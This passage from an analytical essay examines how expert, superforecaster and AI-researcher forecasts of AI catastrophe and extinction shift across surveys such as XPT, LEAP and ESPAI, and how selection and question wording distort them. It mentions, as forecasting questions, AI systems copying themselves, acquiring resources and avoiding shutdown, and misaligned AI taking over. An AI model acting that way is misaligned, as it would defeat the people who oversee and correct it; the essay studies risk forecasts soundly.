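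Because the audience chose to attend a talk with this title, its median of 70% can't show what Harvard, or anyone else, thinks about the risk. The change in its answers is much more informative, since it can show how such people respond to an hour of argument. But the change may be too large, because 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who left early may have been the least impressed. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. The study had no comparison audience at an unrelated talk, and no later survey to find out whether the effect lasted.

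The answer format is another reason to distrust the level. Before the talk, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, and 57% of them answered 40% or more. Choosing at random among the seven ranges would produce a mean of 50% and the same share of answers at 40% or more. This could be a coincidence. 61% of people chose the same range both times, compared with the one in seven or so expected if they had picked at random each time. But after only an hour, most people can remember which range they picked, so even a guess could look like a settled opinion.

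### Two months of argument about AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had people with opposing views on AI risk work together to find out why the XPT's participants had disagreed so strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. It also recruited 11 people whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of the second group came through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from the effective altruism movement.

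The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning at least a million years with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than the usual definition because it leaves out a future in which AI permanently rules a large and fairly rich human population.

Participants read background material, debated online and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. These were their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

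| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't show how common either view is. Most of the gap remained after two months of argument. It shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and the concerned group's median fell from 250 times the sceptical group's to about 170 times.

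Ten of the 11 sceptics changed their forecasts, but the group's median rose by just 0.02 percentage points and its mean fell. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and one of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more feasible. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that wouldn't meet the definition, so their lower forecast may not reflect less concern about AI. The sixth gave no reason. The sceptics' arguments may therefore explain little of the fall.

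The passage of time explains almost none of the change. If a 25% risk were spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, two months without a catastrophe would lower the forecast by only about 0.05 percentage points.

Repeated answers are also hard to compare because the sceptics qualified for the project by giving low forecasts in 2022. When researchers select people for extreme answers, they include some whose answers were extreme partly by chance and who will tend to give less extreme ones next time, an effect called regression to the mean. At least one sceptic had gone from below 1% in the XPT to 3% at the start of the project. The broader definition of the outcome, the release of ChatGPT or an unusually low first answer could explain the increase.

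### A wider question and a longer deadline

Changing the question changed the sceptics' forecasts far more than two months of argument did. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms: extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in the human population because of misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend), and a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median forecast of the chance that at least one of these would happen was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

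The sceptics put the chance that AI will eventually cause something terrible at 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%. The sceptics' figure is 250 times their forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned group's is only twice theirs. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The organisers changed the deadline and the outcomes together, so the medians can't show which mattered more, but other answers suggest it was mainly the deadline. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics gave a median of 1% and the concerned group 32%. Dropping the requirement that humanity never recovers brought the groups closer together, but the concerned group's median was still 32 times the sceptics'. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important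 fields by 2100. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

The wording of the questions raises the usual doubts about these numbers. The questions about 2100 had no equivalent of the low-wellbeing outcome, and few people can have much intuition about the year 3000. Someone who answers 30% for the next thousand years may mean little more than that a lot can go wrong in that time.

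### Predicting their own changes of mind

The organisers also asked participants how they would change their forecasts if particular events happened by 2030. One of the most useful questions was whether the research group METR, or a similar body, would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

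Rosenberg and colleagues calculated this from conditional forecasts. Take a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. Suppose the participant would lower the risk to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the present forecast:

20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%

If the average came to 20% instead, the participant would expect to become less worried and should lower the forecast now. A consistent forecaster can therefore expect to change their mind without knowing in which direction. When several people move the same way, as the concerned group did, either they have all received similar news or at least some of them were inconsistent from the start.

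Judging by their own answers, the same 22 people would still disagree about AI in 2030 almost as much as they did in 2023. That prediction could be wrong, because several questions resolving together might change their minds more than any single question would. People may also misjudge how they will react, whereas the calculation assumes that a sceptic who expects to stay below 1% after bad news will do so.

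Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours instead of 50 or 100. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. But another said that sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to supply a theory. On that view, persistent disagreement doesn't show who is right, because both sides would probably behave the same way if the danger were real.

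### Four months in the 2022 tournament

The XPT's participants had more time but many more questions. In their first, private forecasts, the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.5% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 6%. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap between them had roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

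Karger doesn't put much weight on this convergence. It is statistically significant if each forecast is treated as independent, but the forecasters had spent months discussing the questions with one another. News about AI safety during those months may also have made the experts less worried, regardless of what the superforecasters told them. Forecasts of extinction from AI by 2050 and of extinction from any cause also converged, but large gaps remained.

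The experts' median halved in the tournament even though few people changed their minds. This is possible because one person changing their answer can be enough to halve a median. Suppose 14 of 29 experts say 3% and the other 15 say 6%, so the median is 6%. If one person then moves from 6% to 3%, the median falls to 3%. The real answers were more spread out, so it would probably have taken more than one person, but not necessarily many.

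Karger and colleagues think the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if participants had carefully weighed all the evidence about the distant future, but less so if people mostly look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when no result will come in time to prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

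Participants' accounts suggest more ordinary reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI and felt that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. McCluskey's main success in persuading others was with someone who thought AI might never understand cause and effect, and who became less sure after reading the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. That person probably had other doubts that the two never discussed. Another participant recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been taking part for months and nobody was required to post on the forum.

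Karger saw some debates in which people pointed out facts that others had overlooked, and some debates that made no progress. Sometimes an expert would cite Ord's estimate and a superforecaster would reply that it was only one philosopher's opinion.

Tiredness matters because revising a forecast may have been optional. Clancy writes that participants "could resubmit" after each round of discussion. If someone who did nothing kept their old number, an unchanged forecast might mean that the person had thought again and reached the same answer, or that they had stopped thinking about it. In a true repeat interview, everyone has to give a new answer. The tournament is therefore good evidence that argument didn't persuade many people, but weaker evidence that they would have given the same numbers again if the organisers had given them a blank form.

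Even when forecasters are asked again, it is easy to compare different groups of people by mistake. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Their median was 1%, which is 2.6 times the 0.38% median for all superforecasters in the tournament. But those who took the later survey had a tournament median of 0.225%, so their own median rose more than fourfold under the assumption. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* therefore reports that they "more than quadruple" their forecasts.

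Astral Codex Ten adds that the institute went back to a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, who mostly stuck to their views. These were probably the sceptics from the adversarial collaboration, in which case the follow-up isn't additional evidence.

### Nine months between two LEAP surveys

LEAP has followed a much larger group for longer, but its repeated question was about AI's impact on society, not extinction. In the summer of 2025 panellists gave the probability that AI would reach each level of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale by 2040. On this scale, credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

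To get one number from each person, the institute calculated an expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by the person's probabilities. Someone who gives level 7 and level 8 a 50% chance each has an expected level of 7.5. These were the group averages:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
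| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, a noticeable change of opinion in nine months. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which brought them closer to the experts.

The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. Staying within one point is a loose test of consistency, because a panellist could switch from being certain that AI would be a technology of the decade to being certain that it would be one of the century and still pass. One point is also five times the experts' average rise.

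If those large moves were pure noise, about as many people should have lowered their forecasts as raised them. The percentages correspond to roughly 40 people raising theirs and 29 lowering them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the large moves are weak evidence of a shared trend. The averages also include the many smaller moves, which may show the trend more clearly.

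The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, it replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common first choice. But a small adjustment can change a person's first choice. A superforecaster who gave level 7 a 36% chance and level 8 a 35% chance would only have to move one percentage point from level 7 to level 8, so the change in the averages is a better guide to how far opinion moved.

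None of this shows whether the panel became more worried about extinction, because AI could be as important as agriculture and do enormous good. In the same 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Someone who raised their expected level could have raised, lowered or kept the same estimate of extinction risk.

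At least one project has questioned the same people over several years. In spring 2022, experts, superforecasters and ordinary people made forecasts about public health, war, the economy and climate change for Futurescape's *The tournament*, and they returned in 2023 and 2024. Some forecasts were for twenty years ahead. If the organisers kept asking about twenty years ahead, the target year moved from 2042 to 2044, so even a person whose beliefs stayed the same might have had reason to change their answer. Participants also received feedback on their accuracy between rounds, which helps them learn but makes it harder to measure how much their answers vary when they have learned nothing.

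### How consistent individuals are

A group's median can stay the same while its members change their answers. If five people say 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and the next week the same five say 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, the median is 3% both times, although four of them have changed their answers. In a larger group, random changes like these mostly cancel out, so the median is more repeatable than individual answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median also improved accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions, by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts.

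The median forecast can also change when test-retest reliability is high. Reliability is usually expressed as a correlation, which is 1 when people's second answers follow exactly the same pattern as their first. If everyone doubles their forecast, the correlation is still 1, but the median has doubled. To tell whether opinion is stable, researchers therefore need to report both the correlation and the change in the median.

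The largest relevant study of repeated forecasting, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, measured how consistently people score, rather than whether they repeat their numbers. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys, five of them about forecasting. The questions concerned quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble on a future date. In the probability format, people divided 100% among several ranges. In the quantile format, they gave the values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. These formats closely resemble ESPAI's fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions, respectively.

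The researchers compared each person's accuracy scores in the first and fifth surveys. The correlation was 0.26 for the probability format and 0.58 for the quantile format, so scores in one survey accounted for about 7% and 34% of the variation in the other, respectively. Accuracy in the middle three surveys also predicted accuracy in the first and fifth much better when people answered in quantiles.

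The scoring may be part of the reason. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that when an outcome was unsurprising, everyone's probability forecasts got similar scores, so the scores barely reflected skill. When it was very surprising, the only perfect scores went to poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities in the right place by luck. In the quantile format, some people gave values that fell when they should have risen, apparently because they didn't understand the question.

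These correlations don't measure the reliability of an extinction forecast. Both surveys asked the same questions, but each person switched formats the second time, so nobody's answers were compared with their own earlier answers in the same format. The questions also had outcomes that researchers could soon check. A yes-or-no question about extinction by 2100 has no quantile version unless organisers ask for something like the year by which the risk reaches 1%. Still, if probabilities are such an unreliable measure of skill at forecasting exchange rates, it would be optimistic to assume that one person's percentage for extinction is precise.

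Memory makes it harder to test whether people give the same forecast when asked again. After a day they may repeat what they wrote, and after nine months they will have forgotten their numbers but the world will have changed. A gap of two or three weeks might be a reasonable compromise, with the extinction question hidden among many others and no access to earlier answers. Organisers could also ask people at the end whether they remembered their first forecast, and compare those who did with those who didn't. Nobody appears to have published such a test of extinction forecasts by experts or superforecasters.

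High reliability would not make the forecasts accurate. Someone who writes 5% for every unfamiliar risk is consistent, and so is an expert who read Ord's 10% estimate years ago and has repeated it ever since. A good forecaster, by contrast, should change their answer after important news.

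## Asking new groups in later years

Most of the evidence on how existential risk forecasts change over the years comes from repeated cross-sections, in which organisers ask a new sample of people the same questions each time. Few respondents have answered before, so memory of earlier answers has little effect on the results. But a new sample may hold different opinions from the old one even if nobody has changed their mind.

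### Three rounds of ESPAI

AI Impacts ran ESPAI in 2016, summer 2022 and October 2023, with almost identical questions. The dates below are when the group forecast reaches a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. The percentages are median answers.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
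| "Extremely good" long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Not asked | 5% | 5% |

The task forecast moved by one year between the first two rounds and by 13 years in the following 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The one-year change means little, since Grace and colleagues first published the 2022 forecast as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after improving their code and data cleaning. The 13-year change is much harder to dismiss, because among respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities, chance alone would produce a shift that large about once in 10,000 surveys.

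In 2022 the organisers wrote only to people who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 they added four more venues. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the original two, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. A different mix of countries can't explain the whole 13-year shift either. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected the task milestone about 11 years earlier than the rest, so the mix would account for only about 11 years even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had.

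Forecasts for narrower milestones hardly moved. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 tasks came forward by an average of one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 forecasts, 15 had moved later. The contrast is partly arithmetic, because a milestone that people expect within ten years can't come 13 years closer.

The occupation date is less reliable. Between 2016 and 2022, it moved 28 years later while the task date moved one year earlier, although the two questions describe almost the same achievement. A shift of 20 or 30 years in the occupation date is therefore weak evidence that opinions changed.

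Researchers who expected AI sooner did not need to raise their estimates of the danger. They answered the question about long-run outcomes on the assumption that machines able to do every task would exist at some point, and the general question about extinction had no deadline. Someone who expects such machines in 2047 can therefore answer both questions the same way as someone who expects them in 2060. A question about extinction by a fixed date could have shown an effect of timing, but the organisers first set a time limit in 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare with.

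### Whether the steady 5% is an opinion or a habit

A median can stay at 5% while opinions change, because people favour round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. About one in five therefore answered between 5% and 10%, presumably most of them with exactly 5%, and the median was among their answers. It would have changed only if 12 more respondents in every hundred had answered 10% or more, or eight more had answered below 5%.

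Opinion seems to have shifted between the last two rounds, although the median stayed the same. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, a fall that large would hardly ever happen by chance. If three more people in every hundred had answered 10% or more in 2022, that year's median would have been 10% instead of 5%, and journalists could have reported in 2023 that researchers' fears had halved.

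Dropout can't account for the whole fall in the mean. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the organisers meant everyone to answer it in both years, about a quarter of the 2022 sample is missing, and the least worried people may have been the most likely to drop out. But even if everyone missing had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still higher than the 2023 mean.

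Answers to the questions that mention only extinction and disempowerment suggest that opinion stayed the same. The mean answer to the general version was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. For the version about losing control of AI, it was 20.5% and then 19.4%. In both years, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points for the general version and 29 for the other.

Only 149 people answered one of these versions in 2022 and 162 answered the other, so the means are imprecise. With the versions combined, a real change of up to about three percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected, but a fall of five points, like the one for "extremely bad" outcomes, would probably have shown up. Respondents therefore seem to have become less worried between the same two surveys on one question but not on another.

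This discrepancy has no obvious explanation. In 2023, respondents gave an average of 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes and 16.2% when they judged extinction alone. The discrepancy also casts doubt on layout as the reason for that gap, because the 2022 respondents presumably saw the same layouts and their averages were much closer, at 14% and 15.7%.

Round numbers can't explain why the extinction answers stayed so similar, because the means and the spread stayed the same as well as the medians. The similarity could be explained if most researchers have never worked out a probability of extinction and choose 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% out of habit, according to how uneasy they feel. A new sample would then give much the same spread of answers for as long as researchers in general felt equally uneasy. The survey would be repeatable, but it would measure researchers' unease.

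Answers to other questions about the distant effects of AI have been just as stable. The organisers asked five questions about whether progress would become explosive after machines could do every task. Four of the medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the fifth rose from 50% to 60%. Perhaps nothing in those seven years was relevant to what would happen after such machines arrived. Respondents may also have been unable to tell how the news related to the question. They did predict earlier dates for the machines' arrival after a year of rapid progress, so they evidently respond to events when they can see the relevance.

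Another team got a different median from a similar group. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. According to Grace and colleagues, the respondents' median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. Researchers may have worried less in 2019 and more again by 2022, but a difference in who responded or how the team presented the survey seems at least as likely. If slightly fewer than half the sample answer 5% or more, the median can drop to 2% or 3% without a large difference in opinion.

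### Who answers a survey of AI researchers

Of the people the organisers contacted, 17% took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If worried researchers are more willing to respond, the surveys will overrepresent them. In a January 2024 comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the case in which they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, but in that case only about 20% of all researchers would do so.

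A survey can still show the direction of a change if its bias stays the same from one round to the next, but if the bias varies, the survey could show a change when opinions haven't changed. Suppose 18% of researchers would have given "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance in both 2022 and 2023. For the published shares to be 48% and 38%, those researchers would have had to be 4.2 times as likely to respond as others in 2022 and 2.8 times as likely in 2023.

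Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is so large. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Varying the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations didn't systematically change the response rate. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many committed safety researchers the sample can contain. But Christiano's example doesn't depend on committed safety researchers. The same bias would arise if ordinary researchers who feel uneasy about AI were more willing than others to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future.

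Some of the bias Grace measured works in the opposite direction. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those who responded gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted.

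### Surveys since 2023

A fourth round of ESPAI took place in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for newer surveys in July 2025, Grace replied that the results should be out soon. Grace again described them as "coming soon" in October 2025, and they still don't appear to be public. They would be useful because the organisers again invited authors from six venues, so a comparison with 2023 would avoid the main change in the sample. Forecasts of dates have moved since 2023, with the Metaculus median for human-level AI falling from 2039 that year to 2031 in 2025.

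Other teams have surveyed AI researchers without asking for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threats were not a main concern. Grace criticises what appears to be the same survey for its response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023.

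The team's conclusion is compatible with ESPAI's 5%. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because misinformation is already here. ESPAI's respondents gave similar answers when asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Misinformation came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh.

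The most recent report, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026), describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 35% said slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress.

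The apparently large change over three years may partly reflect different questions, since ESPAI didn't offer stopping as an option and asked about AI progress in general. The figures would also be comparable only if both surveys had reached similar researchers. Even if support for slowing down did rise, researchers may not consider extinction more likely. They might support a slowdown because they worry about cyberattacks or job losses, or because it now seems politically possible.

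### The nearest thing to a second XPT

The institute planned to run the XPT again, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The closest published comparison is a question in LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. The panellists forecast whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe on the same scale as in the XPT, again within five years. They gave one forecast assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. XPT forecasters made no such assumption.

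| Deadline | XPT's AI experts, 2022 | LEAP's experts, slow progress | LEAP's experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

The XPT's median lies between LEAP's two figures for 2030, equals the rapid-progress figure for 2050, and is higher than both for 2100. The difference in forecasting dates matters for 2030, because LEAP's panellists had only four and a half years left until the end of that year, while the XPT's forecasters had about eight. If the XPT experts' 0.35% were spread evenly over their eight years, about 0.2% would remain in mid-2026. The same adjustment would lower the 2100 figure only slightly, from 12% to about 11.5%.

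A reader might want to combine LEAP's two figures into one forecast without an assumption. For a single consistent person this is easy, given a probability for each scenario. It doesn't work for medians. In this invented example, three experts consider only two scenarios, slow and rapid:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if slow | Catastrophe if rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
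| A | 25% | 2% | 4% | 2.5% |
| B | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 25% | 2% | 10% | 2.5% |

The medians for the two scenarios are the same as LEAP's. Combining them with the median chance of rapid progress gives 75% × 2% + 25% × 10%, or 4%, but the median of the experts' own overall forecasts is 2.5%. With other answers, combining the medians could give a figure that is too low instead.

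LEAP also has a moderate scenario, and nobody has published suitable weights for the three scenarios. *Introducing LEAP* gives figures of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, but these are forecasts of how the panel will vote, and the institute collected them almost a year earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in another calculation from the same survey. It divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by that expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. The institute could get an overall forecast by asking each expert how likely each scenario is and combining that person's answers before taking the median.

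If every expert thinks rapid progress is at least as dangerous as slow or moderate progress, no expert's overall forecast can be higher than their forecast for rapid progress. The median overall forecast therefore can't be higher than 10%, the published median for rapid progress. It is probably well below that, unless most experts think rapid progress is almost certain. So if the institute had asked LEAP's experts the XPT's question, their median would probably have been lower than the 12% from the XPT's AI experts.

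That doesn't mean experts have become less worried since 2022. The XPT's 12% came from only 30 people, so a different 30 could easily have given 8% or 15%. LEAP's experts are also a different kind of group. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. If the ninth survey had a similar mix, more than half of its experts were economists or think-tank researchers. Computer scientists could have become much more worried since 2022 without raising the panel's median above the XPT's. The think-tank researchers could also be the most worried people on the panel.

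LEAP's experts may simply be less worried about catastrophes in general. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The XPT's experts, including those who specialised in other risks, gave 20% without assuming rapid progress. In the XPT, people who worried more about one risk tended to worry more about the others, so a panel with fewer worried people should have lower medians for all of them.

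The fivefold gap between LEAP's forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios may also depend partly on how the institute asked the question. Someone who sees both scenarios together can tell that the organisers expect different answers, and may get the second number by multiplying the first. The institute could test this by showing half the panel only the slow scenario and the other half only the rapid one.

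The text of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives medians for experts on this question but not for superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% in the XPT. It does give both groups' forecasts of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%, so superforecasters don't always give lower probabilities than experts to bad outcomes from AI. In the XPT the two groups differed most on outcomes that would kill a large part of humanity, and forecasts about 50 deaths can't show whether that difference has narrowed.

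### How selection changes the median

Even within the XPT, the median depended on which experts the organisers counted. Grace and colleagues list the tournament's medians for extinction from AI by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how much each median might vary with the particular people in the group:

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
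| Nuclear and biological experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The three expert intervals overlap so much that the order of the expert groups could be due to chance. A second tournament could recruit equally qualified AI experts and get a median of 1% or 8%. The superforecasters' interval is narrower because there were 88 of them and most gave low answers.

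About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended effective altruism meetups, and contact with the movement probably made the experts more worried than a random sample of specialists would be. Some may have become worried because of what they heard at a meetup, but others may have gone because they had studied the risks and were already worried. Leaving out everyone who had attended to correct for this effect would be a mistake, because it would exclude some of the specialists who take the danger most seriously.

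About half of the 80 experts reportedly dropped out, which could have made this kind of imbalance worse. Suppose 34 of the 80 had been to a meetup, and ten of them dropped out, along with 31 of the other 46. Meetup attendees would then have gone from 42% of the experts to 62% of those who remained. If they were also much more worried than the rest, the median could have risen sharply without anyone changing a forecast.

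The little evidence on AI experts points the other way. Those who stayed to complete the final survey had a median forecast of 2% for extinction from AI, compared with 3% for the whole group.

Forecasters with good records can also give high estimates. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small group of successful forecasters with ties to effective altruism, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. That same year, the XPT's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. A takeover doesn't have to kill anyone, so the gap might not be twelvefold if both groups had forecast the same outcome. The groups also had different backgrounds. Samotsvety's members had chosen to work together, often on questions about AI, while the institute recruited superforecasters through a company that mostly asks about politics and economics.

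The highest medians come from people who work on these risks for a living. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%.

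ESPAI's 100-year question is the best comparison, because it also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment and had a similar deadline. AI researchers' median answer in 2023 was 5%, which is a fifth of the summit's figure and equal to the lowest answer from anyone at the summit. The summit's question covered every cause, and more than two years separate the surveys, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a fivefold gap. Most of the gap probably comes from whom the organisers asked, since people who think the danger is negligible rarely choose to work on preventing it.

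One critic of the summit survey argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had then encouraged them to read essays by prominent members of the same circle. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that opinions at the meeting varied widely. Opinions did range from 5% to 95%, but the choice of whom to invite would have affected the median even if nobody had read the essays.

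Attendees disagreed about what they were forecasting. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was significantly more likely, but not necessarily bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

Three groups close to the field have now given a forecast of 25%, but for different outcomes. Samotsvety was forecasting a takeover, the summit's attendees were forecasting extinction or disempowerment from any cause, and the concerned participants at the start of the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration were forecasting extinction or an unrecoverable collapse caused by AI. A forecaster with consistent beliefs would probably give three different answers, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. "One in four" may be a natural round number for people who think a disaster is quite likely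 but still expect to avoid it, much as 5% seems to be for AI researchers who think it is unlikely but can't rule it out.

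## How events and news move the numbers

Forecasts of the same event should change between 2022 and 2026 if something relevant happened in those years. Nobody knows the true risk, so it is hard to tell whether people changed their forecasts by the right amount. But researchers can check which events surprised the forecasters, work out how much each surprise should matter, and see whether dated forecasts and polls changed when the news broke.

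### What surprised the forecasters of 2022

The 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. AI progress surprised both groups, and the superforecasters more than the experts. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
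| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts made better forecasts on AI than superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost identical scores overall. Climate technology may be part of the reason. Experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had predicted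 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

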